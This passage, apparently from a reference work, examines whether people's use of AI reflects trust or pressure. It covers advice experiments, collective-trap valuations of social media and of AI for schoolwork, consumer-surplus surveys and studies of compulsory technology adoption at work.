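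Even when they had little trust in the AI, the doctors accepted about a third of its correct diagnoses that contradicted their own. They were free to refuse, and a wrong final answer cost them only a 10-cent bonus. Presumably the AI's suggestion sometimes made them look at the symptoms again and change their minds. If a hospital finds that its doctors accept advice from a system they distrust, it can't conclude from this that they feel forced to.

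Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust without asking people about it. They tested five methods based on the history of each session, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. On new sessions, the best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with reported trust. None of the methods was good at detecting moments of especially high or low trust. Most companies would find it harder to infer trust this way, because they rarely know which of their system's answers were correct.

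### What eight students said

Unlike these rates, interviews can include people's reasons. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students, each lasting 60 to 75 minutes. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering topics, sometimes with the labels removed or swapped, and talked about where they go for help.

These students relied heavily on AI despite their low trust in it. They thought teaching assistants knew the subject and understood where students struggle, but avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent or being a nuisance. One student called AI "terrible at math" but still used it: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". This student relied on AI for lack of alternatives, at least at that hour. A university could test this explanation by having a teaching assistant answer questions at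 night and seeing whether students used AI less.

The researchers did not observe the students' coursework or check how often they asked anyone for help. The comparison tasks showed which explanation a student preferred, but she may use a different source when she is stuck. Students may also exaggerate their doubts about AI when talking to researchers, since admitting to uncritical use is embarrassing. All eight were volunteers from one field, recruited through class forums and referrals. Their interviews show that people can describe themselves as relying heavily on a system they distrust, and suggest why, but can't show how common this is. The interviews also can't support the paper's broader suggestion that trust and reliance may operate independently, and the correlations of about 0.25 are evidence against it.

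### When refusing has a price

Participants in most advice experiments can keep their first answer without penalty, so a switch is fairly good evidence that the advice changed their mind. That inference fails when refusing the advice is burdensome. Suppose the clerk from the earlier examples has to fill in a long form whenever he overrules his tool. He may submit the tool's answer while still believing his own. A researcher would see his high switch rate and wrongly conclude that the advice had persuaded him. None of the ten objective metrics that Raees and Papangelis define would distinguish him from someone who was persuaded.

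An experiment could measure both calibration and captivity by randomly varying the cost of refusing the AI's advice. Participants would answer a question, see the advice and rate how likely it was to be right. Only then would they learn the price of keeping an answer that differs from the advice, which might be nothing for some participants and 20 cents for others. Some of the advice would be wrong, so the researchers could calculate over-reliance and under-reliance at each price.

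If participants switched to the AI's answer in 35 percent of disagreements when refusal was free and in 60 percent when it cost 20 cents, the extra 25 percentage points would be captive use. This comparison would show how much of the use was captive, but not which switches were. To identify those, the researchers could also ask participants privately which answer they believe, with a separate reward for accuracy and no charge for disagreeing with the AI. Someone who submits the AI's answer but privately chooses her own is following advice she does not believe. To learn whether her reliance is also reluctant, the researchers would have to ask whether she approves of the charge.

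Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They start from the observation that solving a problem takes effort and accepting an answer does not. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − λ ÷ (γ + β).

Here P(AI) and P(own) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 0.6 pence to her, she will accept the AI's answer even when its chance of being right is up to 10 percentage points lower than her own, so she may follow the advice while knowing that she is more likely to be right alone.

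Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each one, participants saw the AI's answer and either accepted it or chose to solve the problem themselves. A third earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the problem themselves. The rest also earned 3 pence, with a 6-pence bonus for solving images on which the AI was not confident. Participants accepted the AI's answer 50.5 percent of the time without a bonus, 13.0 percent with the general bonus and 19.9 percent with the targeted one.

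Most of the acceptance without a bonus disappeared when the incentives changed, but this drop probably overstates how much of it was captive. Besides compensating people for their effort, the bonuses came with a 50% cut in the pay for accepting a correct answer. People who are paid enough to give up a tool will use it less even if they like it.

Many of the refusals were also not real rejections of the AI's advice. Some participants said they chose to "solve" an image just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. On images where the AI outperformed people, the general bonus cut acceptance from 73.4 to 29.7 percent, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 81.4 to 84.1 percent. That would be surprising if participants had stopped using the AI's answers. The experiment had only one step, so we can't tell people who copied the AI from those who reached the same answer themselves. It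 also didn't include trust among its main measures, so we don't know whether the people who stopped accepting the advice were the ones who doubted it.

Time pressure is another way to make advice harder to refuse. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a two-step experiment, people relied more on automated advice when they were short of time. *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory study of workers serving a queue of customers, found that a heavier load made participants more willing to use an algorithm's advice. However, hurried people may also make worse judgments, which gives them a good reason to take advice. An experimenter can avoid this problem by adding the pressure only after participants have given their first answer.

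Almog ran a similar experiment in reverse, giving workers a reason not to accept advice. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise 50 blurred images in two steps with an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. A human resources specialist would then score the workers, and the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

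Workers switched in 30.5 percent of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2 percent when it was visible. Their accuracy also fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent when it was visible, although they knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on expected accuracy. Almog assigned workers to the groups at random and told them all the same things about the AI, so a difference in trust is unlikely to explain the results. Workers seem to have rejected advice they would otherwise have taken because they worried about how taking it would look.

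Many employers, by contrast, want their staff to use AI more. Researchers could run a version of Almog's experiment in which the evaluator sees how often workers overrule the AI and favours those who rarely do. If the researchers also asked workers privately which answer they believed, the experiment could show how often people follow advice at work only because someone is watching.

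## Experiments that put a price on having AI and on being rid of it

Economists measure how much someone values a product by finding out the most she would pay to get it (her willingness to pay) or the least she would take to give it up (her willingness to accept). Both amounts reflect all her reasons for using the product, from enthusiasm to the fear of being the only one without it, so a high amount alone doesn't show whether she trusts the product or feels trapped into using it. Some economists have made progress by also asking what price people would put on a world in which nobody has the product.

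### Why participants have reason to be honest

People who expect to bargain have good reason to misstate what something is worth to them. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, removes that reason by setting the price at random.

Suppose an experimenter offers a parent a subscription to an AI model. The parent states how much it is worth to her, and a computer then draws an amount of money at random. If her figure is higher than the amount drawn, she gets the subscription; otherwise, she gets the money. Her figure affects which one she gets, but not the amount drawn.

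Say the subscription is worth $25 to her. If she claims $40 and the computer draws $30, she gets the subscription instead of $30. If she claims $10 and the computer draws $15, she gets $15 instead of the subscription. If she states $25, she always gets whichever she values more.

The procedure also works for giving something up. The participant states the lowest payment she would accept for the product, and the computer draws an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gives up the product and receives the full offer.

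The method depends on people understanding the rules. In the study of parents described below, only 49.9 percent correctly answered a question about the procedure, and the researchers excluded the rest. Excluding them makes the resulting prices more trustworthy, but the prices come only from the half of parents who found the rules easier to follow.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A standard valuation measures how much a person would have to be paid to give up a product while everyone else keeps it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this overstates the benefit of any product that makes life worse for people who go without it. A November 2024 draft of the paper compares the two quantities below.

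Individual value = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

Collective value = u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0)

Here u stands for how well off a person is. The first entry in the brackets is 1 if she uses the product and 0 if she doesn't, the second is the share of other people who use it, and p is the price. Individual value compares using the product with going without it while others use it, and collective value compares using it with a world in which it doesn't exist.

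Suppose a freelancer and her rivals all have a free AI tool, and she is $10 a month worse off than if nobody had it, perhaps because clients now expect faster work at lower rates. If she alone gave it up, she would be $60 a month worse off than if nobody had it. She would therefore demand the difference, $50 a month, to give up the tool, and this is its individual value to her. She would also pay $10 a month for nobody to have it, so its collective value to her is minus $10.

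She is in a collective trap, which exists when the individual value is positive and the collective value is negative. This can happen only if other people's use harms those who go without. Without that harm, the two values are equal and the standard valuation is correct.

### TikTok and Instagram on campus

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main analysis covers 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. After a practice round about a ride-sharing app, users went through three steps.

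1. Each user chose between deactivating her account for four weeks in return for a payment and keeping it, while nobody else at her university deactivated. A series of offers narrowed down the payment she needed to a range of $20.
2. She made the same kind of choice again, on the understanding that the researchers would also offer every other participating student at her university money to deactivate.
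3. She chose between deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including her own, and leaving all of them active. Further choices added money to one option until her price was clear. A student who wanted everyone to leave could show how strongly by turning down money to keep the accounts active.

In the third step, the researchers promised to pay every other student just enough to compensate them for losing their accounts, so that a participant would not vote to keep TikTok only for the sake of those who liked it. If the student whose choice counted went back to the app early, the deactivation would end for everyone and she would receive nothing.

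The researchers restated their results in a policy brief, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone for four weeks | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when other students were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
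| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share who said they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The TikTok result is clearer than the Instagram one. Most TikTok users wanted money to leave on their own, yet most would also have paid for everyone to leave. On Instagram, fewer than half would have paid for everyone to leave, and the median user valued keeping everyone's accounts at $10. Instagram's average value is negative only because some users would have paid a lot for everyone to leave.

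Students who disliked technology companies, or phones in general, might vote against any app. To check this, the researchers repeated the same steps with 272 other students for navigation apps such as Google Maps. The individual and collective values were both positive, and only 5 percent of respondents wanted a world without the apps. The collective value was still lower than the individual one, so a general dislike of technology may explain part of the gap for Instagram. However, the Instagram gap was significantly larger than the gap for navigation apps.

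The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, mentioned by 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction. An addicted user might keep scrolling even if her friends left, so wanting the app gone doesn't necessarily mean that other people are keeping her on it.

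The third step involved real money, but the stakes were weak. A campus-wide deactivation required the researchers to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. They concede in the draft that the approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Participants in the Instagram and Maps experiments put the chance of a deactivation at around 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less hostile to Instagram. Even so, one randomly chosen student per university would have made the decision, so each participant knew that her answer would probably not count.

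The participants were also self-selected. Of the users who began the surveys, only 57 percent on TikTok and 46 percent on Instagram agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users, 57 percent of those who agreed preferred a world without the platform, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. The true share of trapped users is therefore probably lower than the experiment suggests, though unlikely to be close to zero.

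### Would trapped users leave if their friends did?

When other students were also asked to leave, about 70 percent of users still wanted payment to do so, down from about 90 percent. Most users would apparently have stayed even if many fellow students had left.

That matters because there are two kinds of trap. In a coordination failure, each person would happily stop using the product if the others did, so an agreement to stop would hold without enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if nobody used the product, but each person prefers to use it whatever the others do, so an agreement to stop would have to be enforced. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues think their results may point to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people like an app best when few others have it.

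The term captive use therefore misses some users who wish the product did not exist. It fits users trapped in a coordination failure, who would leave if everyone else did. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a user would carry on even after everyone else had left, so her use would not count as captive. She would still wish that the product did not exist, so it would be odd to read her use as a sign that the product serves her.

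The experiment can't show how many users are in each position, because the second step removed only part of the pressure. Other students could refuse the offer, and friends elsewhere would keep their accounts. Participants estimated that about 60 percent of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students.

### Parents and AI for schoolwork

Three of the same economists later applied the idea to AI. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked parents of 13- to 18-year-olds how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's AI assistant. The subscription, worth $60, was for the teenager's schoolwork. The two main experiments, in spring 2025, had 1,992 participants, 993 of them in the first.

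Each parent stated a price four times, assuming in turn that 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. In the first experiment, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every additional ten percentage points of use by other teenagers. It went from roughly $17 at 20 percent use to roughly $28 at 80 percent, an increase of more than 60 percent.

The product was the same in every scenario, so the extra $11 came from other teenagers' use of it. That $11 measures captive demand, which is demand that shrinks when fewer rivals use a product. If the trend continued in a straight line, parents would still pay nearly half of the $28 when no other teenager used the tool. This extrapolation goes beyond the data, but it suggests that competition adds to a demand that would exist anyway.

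*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, a 2025 working paper by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, explains that one participant in 100 would receive a prize, based on the scenario closest to actual use in the parent's region. Almost every region in the data had a usage rate above 70 percent, so the answers for 20 and 40 percent use had little chance of costing anyone money. Parents didn't know this, and rated all four scenarios as fairly likely.

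Parents who answer for four scenarios in a row may also guess what the researchers are looking for. In a follow-up, 186 parents each saw only one scenario. The average price was $17.98 at 20 percent use and $26.02 at 80 percent. This 45 percent increase is smaller than in the first experiment, but it can't come from parents trying to keep their answers consistent.

### What a warning changed

All parents in the first experiment read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students use it. About half also read that high school students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it.

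Parents who read the warning went from thinking, on average, that AI improved students' skills to thinking that it harmed them. The warning hardly changed what they would pay. The estimated effect was a drop of 36 cents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83. But 57 percent of the warned parents said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of the others.

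This is what we would expect of parents in a trap. A parent who becomes convinced that AI is harmful has more reason to want it gone, but her child still has to compete with classmates who use it.

Warnings can lower demand. In the second experiment, which left out the sentence about benefits, the same warning lowered willingness to pay by about $4, or nearly a fifth. A later experiment with a stronger warning also found a drop. In both, parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI, so evidence of harm can make parents less keen on AI without removing the pressure to keep up.

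Another follow-up compared two educational products with 202 parents. Khanmigo is a tutoring system that guides students through a problem, while Photomath solves it for them. Parents were willing to pay more when more other teenagers used a product, and the increase was about the same for both. But 56 percent of parents supported a ban on AI maths solvers, while 39 percent supported a ban on tutors like Khanmigo. A company that looked only at how demand spreads would therefore miss that parents disapprove of one product more than the other.

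### Pressure, or learning from others?

A parent who hears that 80 percent of teenagers use AI might infer that it is good, which economists call social learning. If social learning explains the higher prices, they reflect growing confidence in the product rather than a trap.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues ran two experiments, reasoning that parents who had learned that AI was good would be less inclined to ban it. In the first, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban differed by about 2 percentage points between the groups, but with so few people the true difference could have been more than 10 points in either direction.

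In the second test, which was larger, the researchers told 674 parents that either about 40 or about 80 percent of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Both figures came from real survey responses. The two groups' own estimates of AI use ended up 15 percentage points apart, so the information had changed their beliefs. Yet their ratings of Claude Pro's quality differed by only 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban by about 3 percentage points. Neither difference was statistically significant. Parents who heard the higher figure also did not rate AI literacy as significantly more important for their child's future.

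The quality ratings are better evidence against social learning than the answers about a ban are. Someone who learns from other families that AI raises grades may want a ban just as much, because an effective tool is harder to compete against. The larger test also did not measure what parents would pay, so it does not show a price rising while perceived quality stays the same. Social learning is probably not the main explanation, but it may play a small part.

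The parents' own explanations also suggest pressure, though less strongly than the prices do. In the first main experiment, 458 parents explained why they let their own teenager use AI even though they wanted no student to use it. About 20 percent mentioned the risk of falling behind or something similar, the most common of seven categories. Only 2 percent said the school required AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues regard 20 percent as a minimum, since many answers gave an opinion of AI without explaining the parent's decision.

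### Three objections

Parents had money at stake when they showed demand for the AI subscription, but not when they said they wanted AI banned from schools. Some of those who favoured a ban might object if a school tried to introduce one.

The social media experiment gives an idea of how far such answers can differ from choices involving money, because it included both kinds of question. Among TikTok users, 33 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform, but 60 percent would have paid to remove it from campus. Among Instagram users, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it and 46 percent would have paid to remove it. The questions also differed in scope, since the first was about the whole world permanently and the second was about one campus for four weeks. People who said they would prefer a world without a platform were still more likely to pay to remove it.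 The 44 and 57 percent of parents are therefore best read as evidence that many would like a ban, not as a forecast of how many would back one if it cost them something.

Behaviour under real bans is hard to interpret too. According to *Why Bans Fail*, a May 2026 research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, roughly one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with the country's recent social media ban. About two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers considered compliance worthwhile. Low compliance might mean that teenagers never wanted the ban, but trapped users would also stay on a platform while most of their friends did.

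The second objection is that the parents were choosing for somebody else. Whether use is endorsed depends on what the user thinks of it, and nobody asked the teenagers who would be using the AI. A sixteen-year-old may love a tool that his mother buys with misgivings. The experiments show reluctant purchasing. Buyers and users could also differ in a company whose managers buy AI licences for their staff because competitors have done so.

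People can also dislike a competition without distrusting the product that fuels it. A runner who wants a new kind of shoe banned probably thinks the shoe works, and that is why she has to buy a pair. Of the parents, 77.6 percent agreed that AI would help their child now but worried about its long-term effects. They seem to trust the tool to improve schoolwork but doubt that it will develop skills. The working paper concluded that "social pressure rather than trust" can drive adoption, but none of its experiments measured trust. The parents' answers do support the claim that many of them are reluctant, in that they would prefer an arrangement in which their child did not need the product, however well it works.

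### A model of the AI rat race

Economists had described traps of this kind long before chatbots. In *Clubs with entrapment* (2003), Avinash Dixit modelled a club that people join because staying out gets more unpleasant as the club grows, until everyone is a member and wishes it had never started. This can happen even if nobody is irrational, addicted or misinformed.

The model in the parents' study adds a delayed cost. A parent is in what the researchers call an AI rat race when

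L + p ≤ G ≤ L + p + F + K.

A parent buys the AI tool if G, the short-run benefit of giving it to her child when other children have it, is at least L + p, where L is the long-run damage to her child's skills and p is the price. She would also prefer a ban if G is no more than L + p + F + K, where F is the harm that other children's use does to a child without AI, and K is what her child would lose in the long run from everyone else's skills getting worse.

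Suppose L is worth $10 to her, p is $20, F is $25 and K is $5. She buys if the short-run benefit is at least $30, and she prefers a ban if it is at most $60. At a benefit of $40, buying leaves her $10 better off than refusing, given what other families do, but $20 worse off than if no child had AI. A larger F widens the range of benefits at which she both buys AI and prefers a ban. This gives a company a perverse incentive to make life harder for people without its product, since doing so can raise demand.

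The model does less well at explaining why the first warning left demand unchanged. Learning that AI does more damage should raise L and make some parents stop buying. The full model also includes an opposing effect: a child's skills are worth more when other students are skilled, so if other students' skills also decline, the child has less to lose. The two effects could cancel out exactly, but that would take some luck. Demand fell in the second experiment and after the stronger warning, which fits the simpler prediction that more expected harm reduces demand.

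### What users would need to give up generative AI

The largest valuations of AI measure only the individual price, meaning what a person would need to be paid to give it up. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to plot a demand curve and estimate the payment users would need.

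The average was $124.50 a month and the median about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a benefit to American consumers of $172 billion a year. Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

In July 2025 the same method produced an average of $98, a median of about $3 and a total of $116 billion. Collis and Brynjolfsson put the total for 2024 at $97 billion in a newspaper article that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Nguyen's online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, gives the most recent estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the total grew over those months because there were more users.

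These offers were hypothetical, so nobody received money or lost access, and people do not always predict well what they would do for a real payment. The average also depends heavily on a minority. Twelve percent of respondents refused even $500, and if each of them is counted as needing exactly $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the true average could be higher, since some of these people might have wanted far more.

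People may demand a high price to give up AI whether they trust it or are captive to it. The programmer from the earlier examples might ask for $300 to go without AI for a month because she likes working with her coding assistant, while the clerk might ask for the same amount because his quota would stay the same and he could lose his job if he missed it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median amount people required to give up AI was about $9 higher among those who used it for work, after adjusting for differences such as how often they used it. Both the programmer and the clerk would contribute to that result.

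The survey question also leaves everyone else's access unchanged, so the answers include the disadvantage of being the only person without AI. On average, TikTok users needed $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. With generative AI, people might need either more or less money to give it up alone than to give it up along with everyone else. Other people's use may hurt a non-user who competes with them for grades or contracts, but it may also help her by making services cheaper or speeding up research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not count these side effects. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about a month in which nobody has AI. Companies could also ask their own users.

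Because respondents imagined losing every AI tool at once, these prices largely leave out switching costs, which hold a customer captive to one company's product rather than to AI in general.

The low median may be more informative than the high average. If half of users would really accept about $11 to go without AI for a month, most of that half can't be very attached to it or under much pressure to use it. But a month may be too short to reveal attachment or pressure, since a student could take the money in July, when she has no coursework and no classmates to keep up with.

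## Studies of workplaces where use is compulsory

An employee cannot sell her access to a system that her job requires, so the pricing experiments are little help in telling whether she wants it. Researchers who study business software faced this problem decades before employers began ordering staff to use AI. Their standard theory of why people adopt a technology assumed that use was voluntary.

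### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis's technology acceptance model, published in 1989, explains a person's use of a system through two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much she thinks the system will improve her work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort she expects it to take. These beliefs influence her attitude toward using the system, then her intention to use it, and then her actual use. Lee and See apply the same sequence to trust.

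The last step works only if she is free to act on her intention. Vehring, Riemer and Klein (2011), in *Don't Pressure Me!*, point out that researchers who use the model usually assume this freedom, although in most organisations management adopts a system and staff have to use it.

When people are strictly required to use a system, asking whether they intend to use it is almost pointless. A clerk who uses a tool only because he could lose his job for refusing intends to use it next month, and so does a colleague who loves it. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, no belief about the system can predict it. Attitudes toward the system can still vary widely, so researchers can learn more by asking about those.

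In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined the model with several rivals in the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). UTAUT treats voluntariness as a moderator, meaning that it has no direct effect on intention but changes how strongly social influence affects it. Social influence is the pressure a person feels from bosses, colleagues and others whose opinion matters to her. According to Vehring and colleagues, it had a significant effect on intention only where use was compulsory.

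Venkatesh and colleagues attributed this effect of social influence to compliance, which here means going along with other people's wishes rather than following a system's prompts. Compliance explains the effect better than employees learning from colleagues that the system is good, because such learning should make social influence matter in voluntary settings too. If employees' intentions to use a system follow their bosses' wishes more closely than their own view of its usefulness, that is a modest sign of captive use.

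Studies have found conflicting direct effects of voluntariness on people's intention to adopt a system. Ritu Agarwal and Jayesh Prasad found in 1997 that people who felt free to choose were less likely to intend to adopt one. Craig Van Slyke and colleagues found the opposite in 2010, perhaps because people resist pressure. Both findings could be right if an order gets people to start using a system and resentment builds up later, but that is a guess.

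### Attitudes at a bank

Brown, Massey, Montoya-Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, tested acceptance models in a field study of compulsory use in banking. As they expected, the relationships in the models differed from the usual ones. This makes sense if employees' intention to use a system depends largely on being ordered to use it, rather than on their opinion of it.

*Managing Change in Mandatory Adoption Situations* (Massey, Montoya-Weiss and Brown, 1997) appears to describe an early stage of the same project. A holding company had bought nearly 30 banks in about a decade and was moving them all to the same hardware and software. The researchers interviewed staff and sent a questionnaire to about 2,000 employees at 20 of the banks. They wanted to explain what employees thought of the new system and what benefits they saw in the change, rather than predict who would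 use it.

Attitudes to a new system are hard to interpret when other things change with it. Staff at these banks got a new owner, a new computer system and probably new working routines at about the same time, so those who said they disliked the system may have been thinking of the takeover. The same difficulty is likely when an employer introduces AI during a round of redundancies.

### Accepting a system that one has to use

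Symbolic adoption is a person's mental acceptance of a system whose use is compulsory. The concept goes back to a 1970 paper by Gerald Klonglan and Walter Coward. In 2004 Fiona Nah, Xin Tan and Soon Hing Teh applied it to enterprise software, which handles work such as an organisation's accounts and purchasing. They measured this acceptance with a questionnaire and sought to explain it, rather than use.

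Asking staff whether they accept a system is a better way to tell if they endorse using it than counting logins. But staff may exaggerate their acceptance if they think their manager will see the answers. The wording of the questions also matters, because people can be content to use software, such as a payroll system, without being enthusiastic about it.

Heidenreich and Talke (2020), in *Consequences of mandated usage of innovations in organizations*, distinguish mandatory adoption, where management has decided that staff will use a system, from how employees react to that decision. They call the reaction symbolic adoption if the employee would have adopted the system anyway, and forced adoption if she would rather have refused. Forced adoption is close to what this reference calls reluctant reliance.

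The pilot from the earlier examples fits neither category well, because she approves of a rule that makes her use the autopilot more than she would choose to. To classify her, a researcher would have to ask both what she would do without the rule and whether she wants the rule to stay.

Heidenreich and Talke also distinguish resistance, which is reluctance to adopt, from opposition, which is acting on that reluctance. Some resistance comes from a general dislike of change, and some from a poor opinion of the particular system. The second kind matters more to a manager who wants to know whether the system is any good, but both can lead to the same behaviour.

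Heidenreich and Talke argue that employees who cannot refuse a system oppose it in other ways. They may lose motivation, put off tasks that involve the system, make excuses, call in sick, change jobs or protest openly. Doctors at the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles rebelled against a computerised system for entering medical orders and forced the hospital to withdraw it after it had reached two-thirds of the 870-bed hospital. Someone reading a usage report from the week before the withdrawal might have concluded that the introduction was a success.

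There is little evidence for this account. Heidenreich and Talke built their model from a review of 36 articles, only ten of which dealt exclusively with forced adoption, and did not test it on employees. The model is therefore best used as a list of things to look for.

### Choice as managers describe it and as staff see it

A company can also pressure staff without giving an order. Vehring and colleagues distinguish espoused voluntariness (management's claim that staff may choose) from perceived voluntariness (whether staff feel they have a choice).

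One study examined a German financial services company that introduced Sametime, an IBM messaging system that showed employees which colleagues were available. Because managers could have used it for surveillance, German rules required the workers' council to agree to it. Management made using the system voluntary. After it reached the head office in 2010, the researchers interviewed 13 employees from ten teams in a department of 182. Twelve of the 13 used it.

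According to Vehring and colleagues, the promise of free choice seems to have been necessary to introduce the system, but it may later have stopped the system from spreading to everyone. A messaging system is of little use to someone whose colleagues are not on it, so both managers and keen colleagues have a reason to press the rest to join. Someone who gives in to her team may be captive even though use is officially voluntary.

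The study draws on 13 interviews from one department, so it can't show how often this happens, but it gives a good reason not to classify use as voluntary from a policy document alone. People under the same policy can differ in how much freedom they think they have, and some may be wrong. An employee who uses a tool only because she mistakenly believes it is compulsory might stop after one email from her manager saying it is optional.

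### Five possible signs of unwilling use

These studies suggest several ways that reluctant staff might behave when they have to use a system. None of these behaviours proves reluctance, and the evidence for some is indirect.

**Use that stops at the required minimum.** If an employer requires ten AI-assisted cases a week and most staff do exactly ten, they probably keep using the AI because it is required. This would fit what Heidenreich and Talke call covert opposition, in which people quietly keep as much of their old routine as they can. But the employer may have set the quota at ten because that is roughly how many suitable cases people get. The pattern is stronger evidence of reluctance if the number of suitable cases varies a lot from person to person.

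Employees may explore few of an AI system's features because they resent it, but also because they need only one or have no time to learn the others. Courtney Miller and colleagues described a "productivity pressure paradox", in which an employer demands more output from AI without giving staff time to build the skills. Support from managers also matters. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Some of that support may have felt like pressure.

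**Workarounds.** Heidenreich and Talke give the example of a sales manager who concentrates on familiar products and neglects to promote a new one. With AI, a workaround may instead be a sign that a worker is willing to use the technology. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by WalkMe, a company that sells software for getting staff to use other software, in which 89.2 percent of Generation Z workers said they used AI tools that their employer had not provided or approved. Such a worker might look like an opponent of AI in the company's logs because she hardly uses the official assistant, when she actually prefers a rival product.

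A clerk who distrusts an AI tool might decide each application by hand and then run it through the tool to satisfy the rule. No survey here measured exactly this, but some come close. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on WalkMe's latest survey of 2,037 American workers, half of whom said they had at some point spent longer on a task with AI than it would have taken by hand. The *Work AI Index* (Work AI Institute, 2026), a survey of 6,000 digital workers linked to the AI vendor Glean, describes a large amount of hidden human labour around AI, though 75 percent of respondents said that AI made them more productive. These findings do not necessarily indicate distrust, because people are often slow with a tool they are still learning, and some check the output of a tool they are glad to have.

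**Use that falls when nobody checks** would be the most telling sign of reluctant reliance, because the absence of checks comes closest to removing the requirement to use the system. But observation can also reduce reliance, as it did among Almog's freelancers. Managers also tend to check most closely just after they introduce a system. By the time they stop, the novelty has worn off and the first project may have ended, either of which could reduce use. An employer could avoid this problem by lifting the requirement for some staff at random.

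### Orders to use AI

Some employers have explicitly required staff to use AI. The e-commerce company Shopify told its staff that effective AI use was "a fundamental expectation", and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*).

Milder pressure seems to be common. According to Macao News, about three-quarters of the 1,047 professionals surveyed by the hiring platform Howdy said their employer expected them to use AI. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), by SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, found that 45 percent of entry-level and early-career staff reported pressure to use AI.

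Howdy's results show that people can feel pressure to use AI without disapproving of their employer's approach to it. In its survey, 22 percent of respondents felt pressure to use AI in situations where they were not comfortable, yet 92 percent agreed with their leadership's approach to AI. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 14 percent felt the pressure and still agreed with the approach. They may resemble the pilot. They may also like the general policy but dislike what it makes them do in their daily work, and some were perhaps reluctant to criticise their employer in a survey about work.

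Employers can make AI hard to avoid without formally requiring it. More than half of the workers in WalkMe's 2026 survey said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time, CIO Dive reported. *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations* (In Business Phoenix) describes a survey by the careers company ResumeTemplates in which 31 percent of workers said their workload had increased since their company introduced AI, and 16 percent said it had fallen. AI may not have caused all of that increase. ResumeTemplates' career strategist pointed out that after years of layoffs, many remaining employees are covering for people who have left.

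*The Performative AI Problem* (Sneider, 2026) summarises a *Harvard Business Review* study of more than 2,000 people, and the results look very much like reluctant reliance. Employees with high anxiety used AI for 65 percent of their tasks, compared with 42 percent for those with low anxiety. The anxious group also averaged 4.6 on a five-point scale of resistance, compared with 2.1 for the other group, so ranking employees by use would have put the more resistant group first.

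Anxiety may not have driven the extra use, since people whose jobs AI can largely do have more opportunities to use it as well as more reason to worry about it. The average resistance score of 4.6, which is close to the maximum, would also be unsurprising if the researchers sorted people into groups partly by their hostility to AI.

### Use for show

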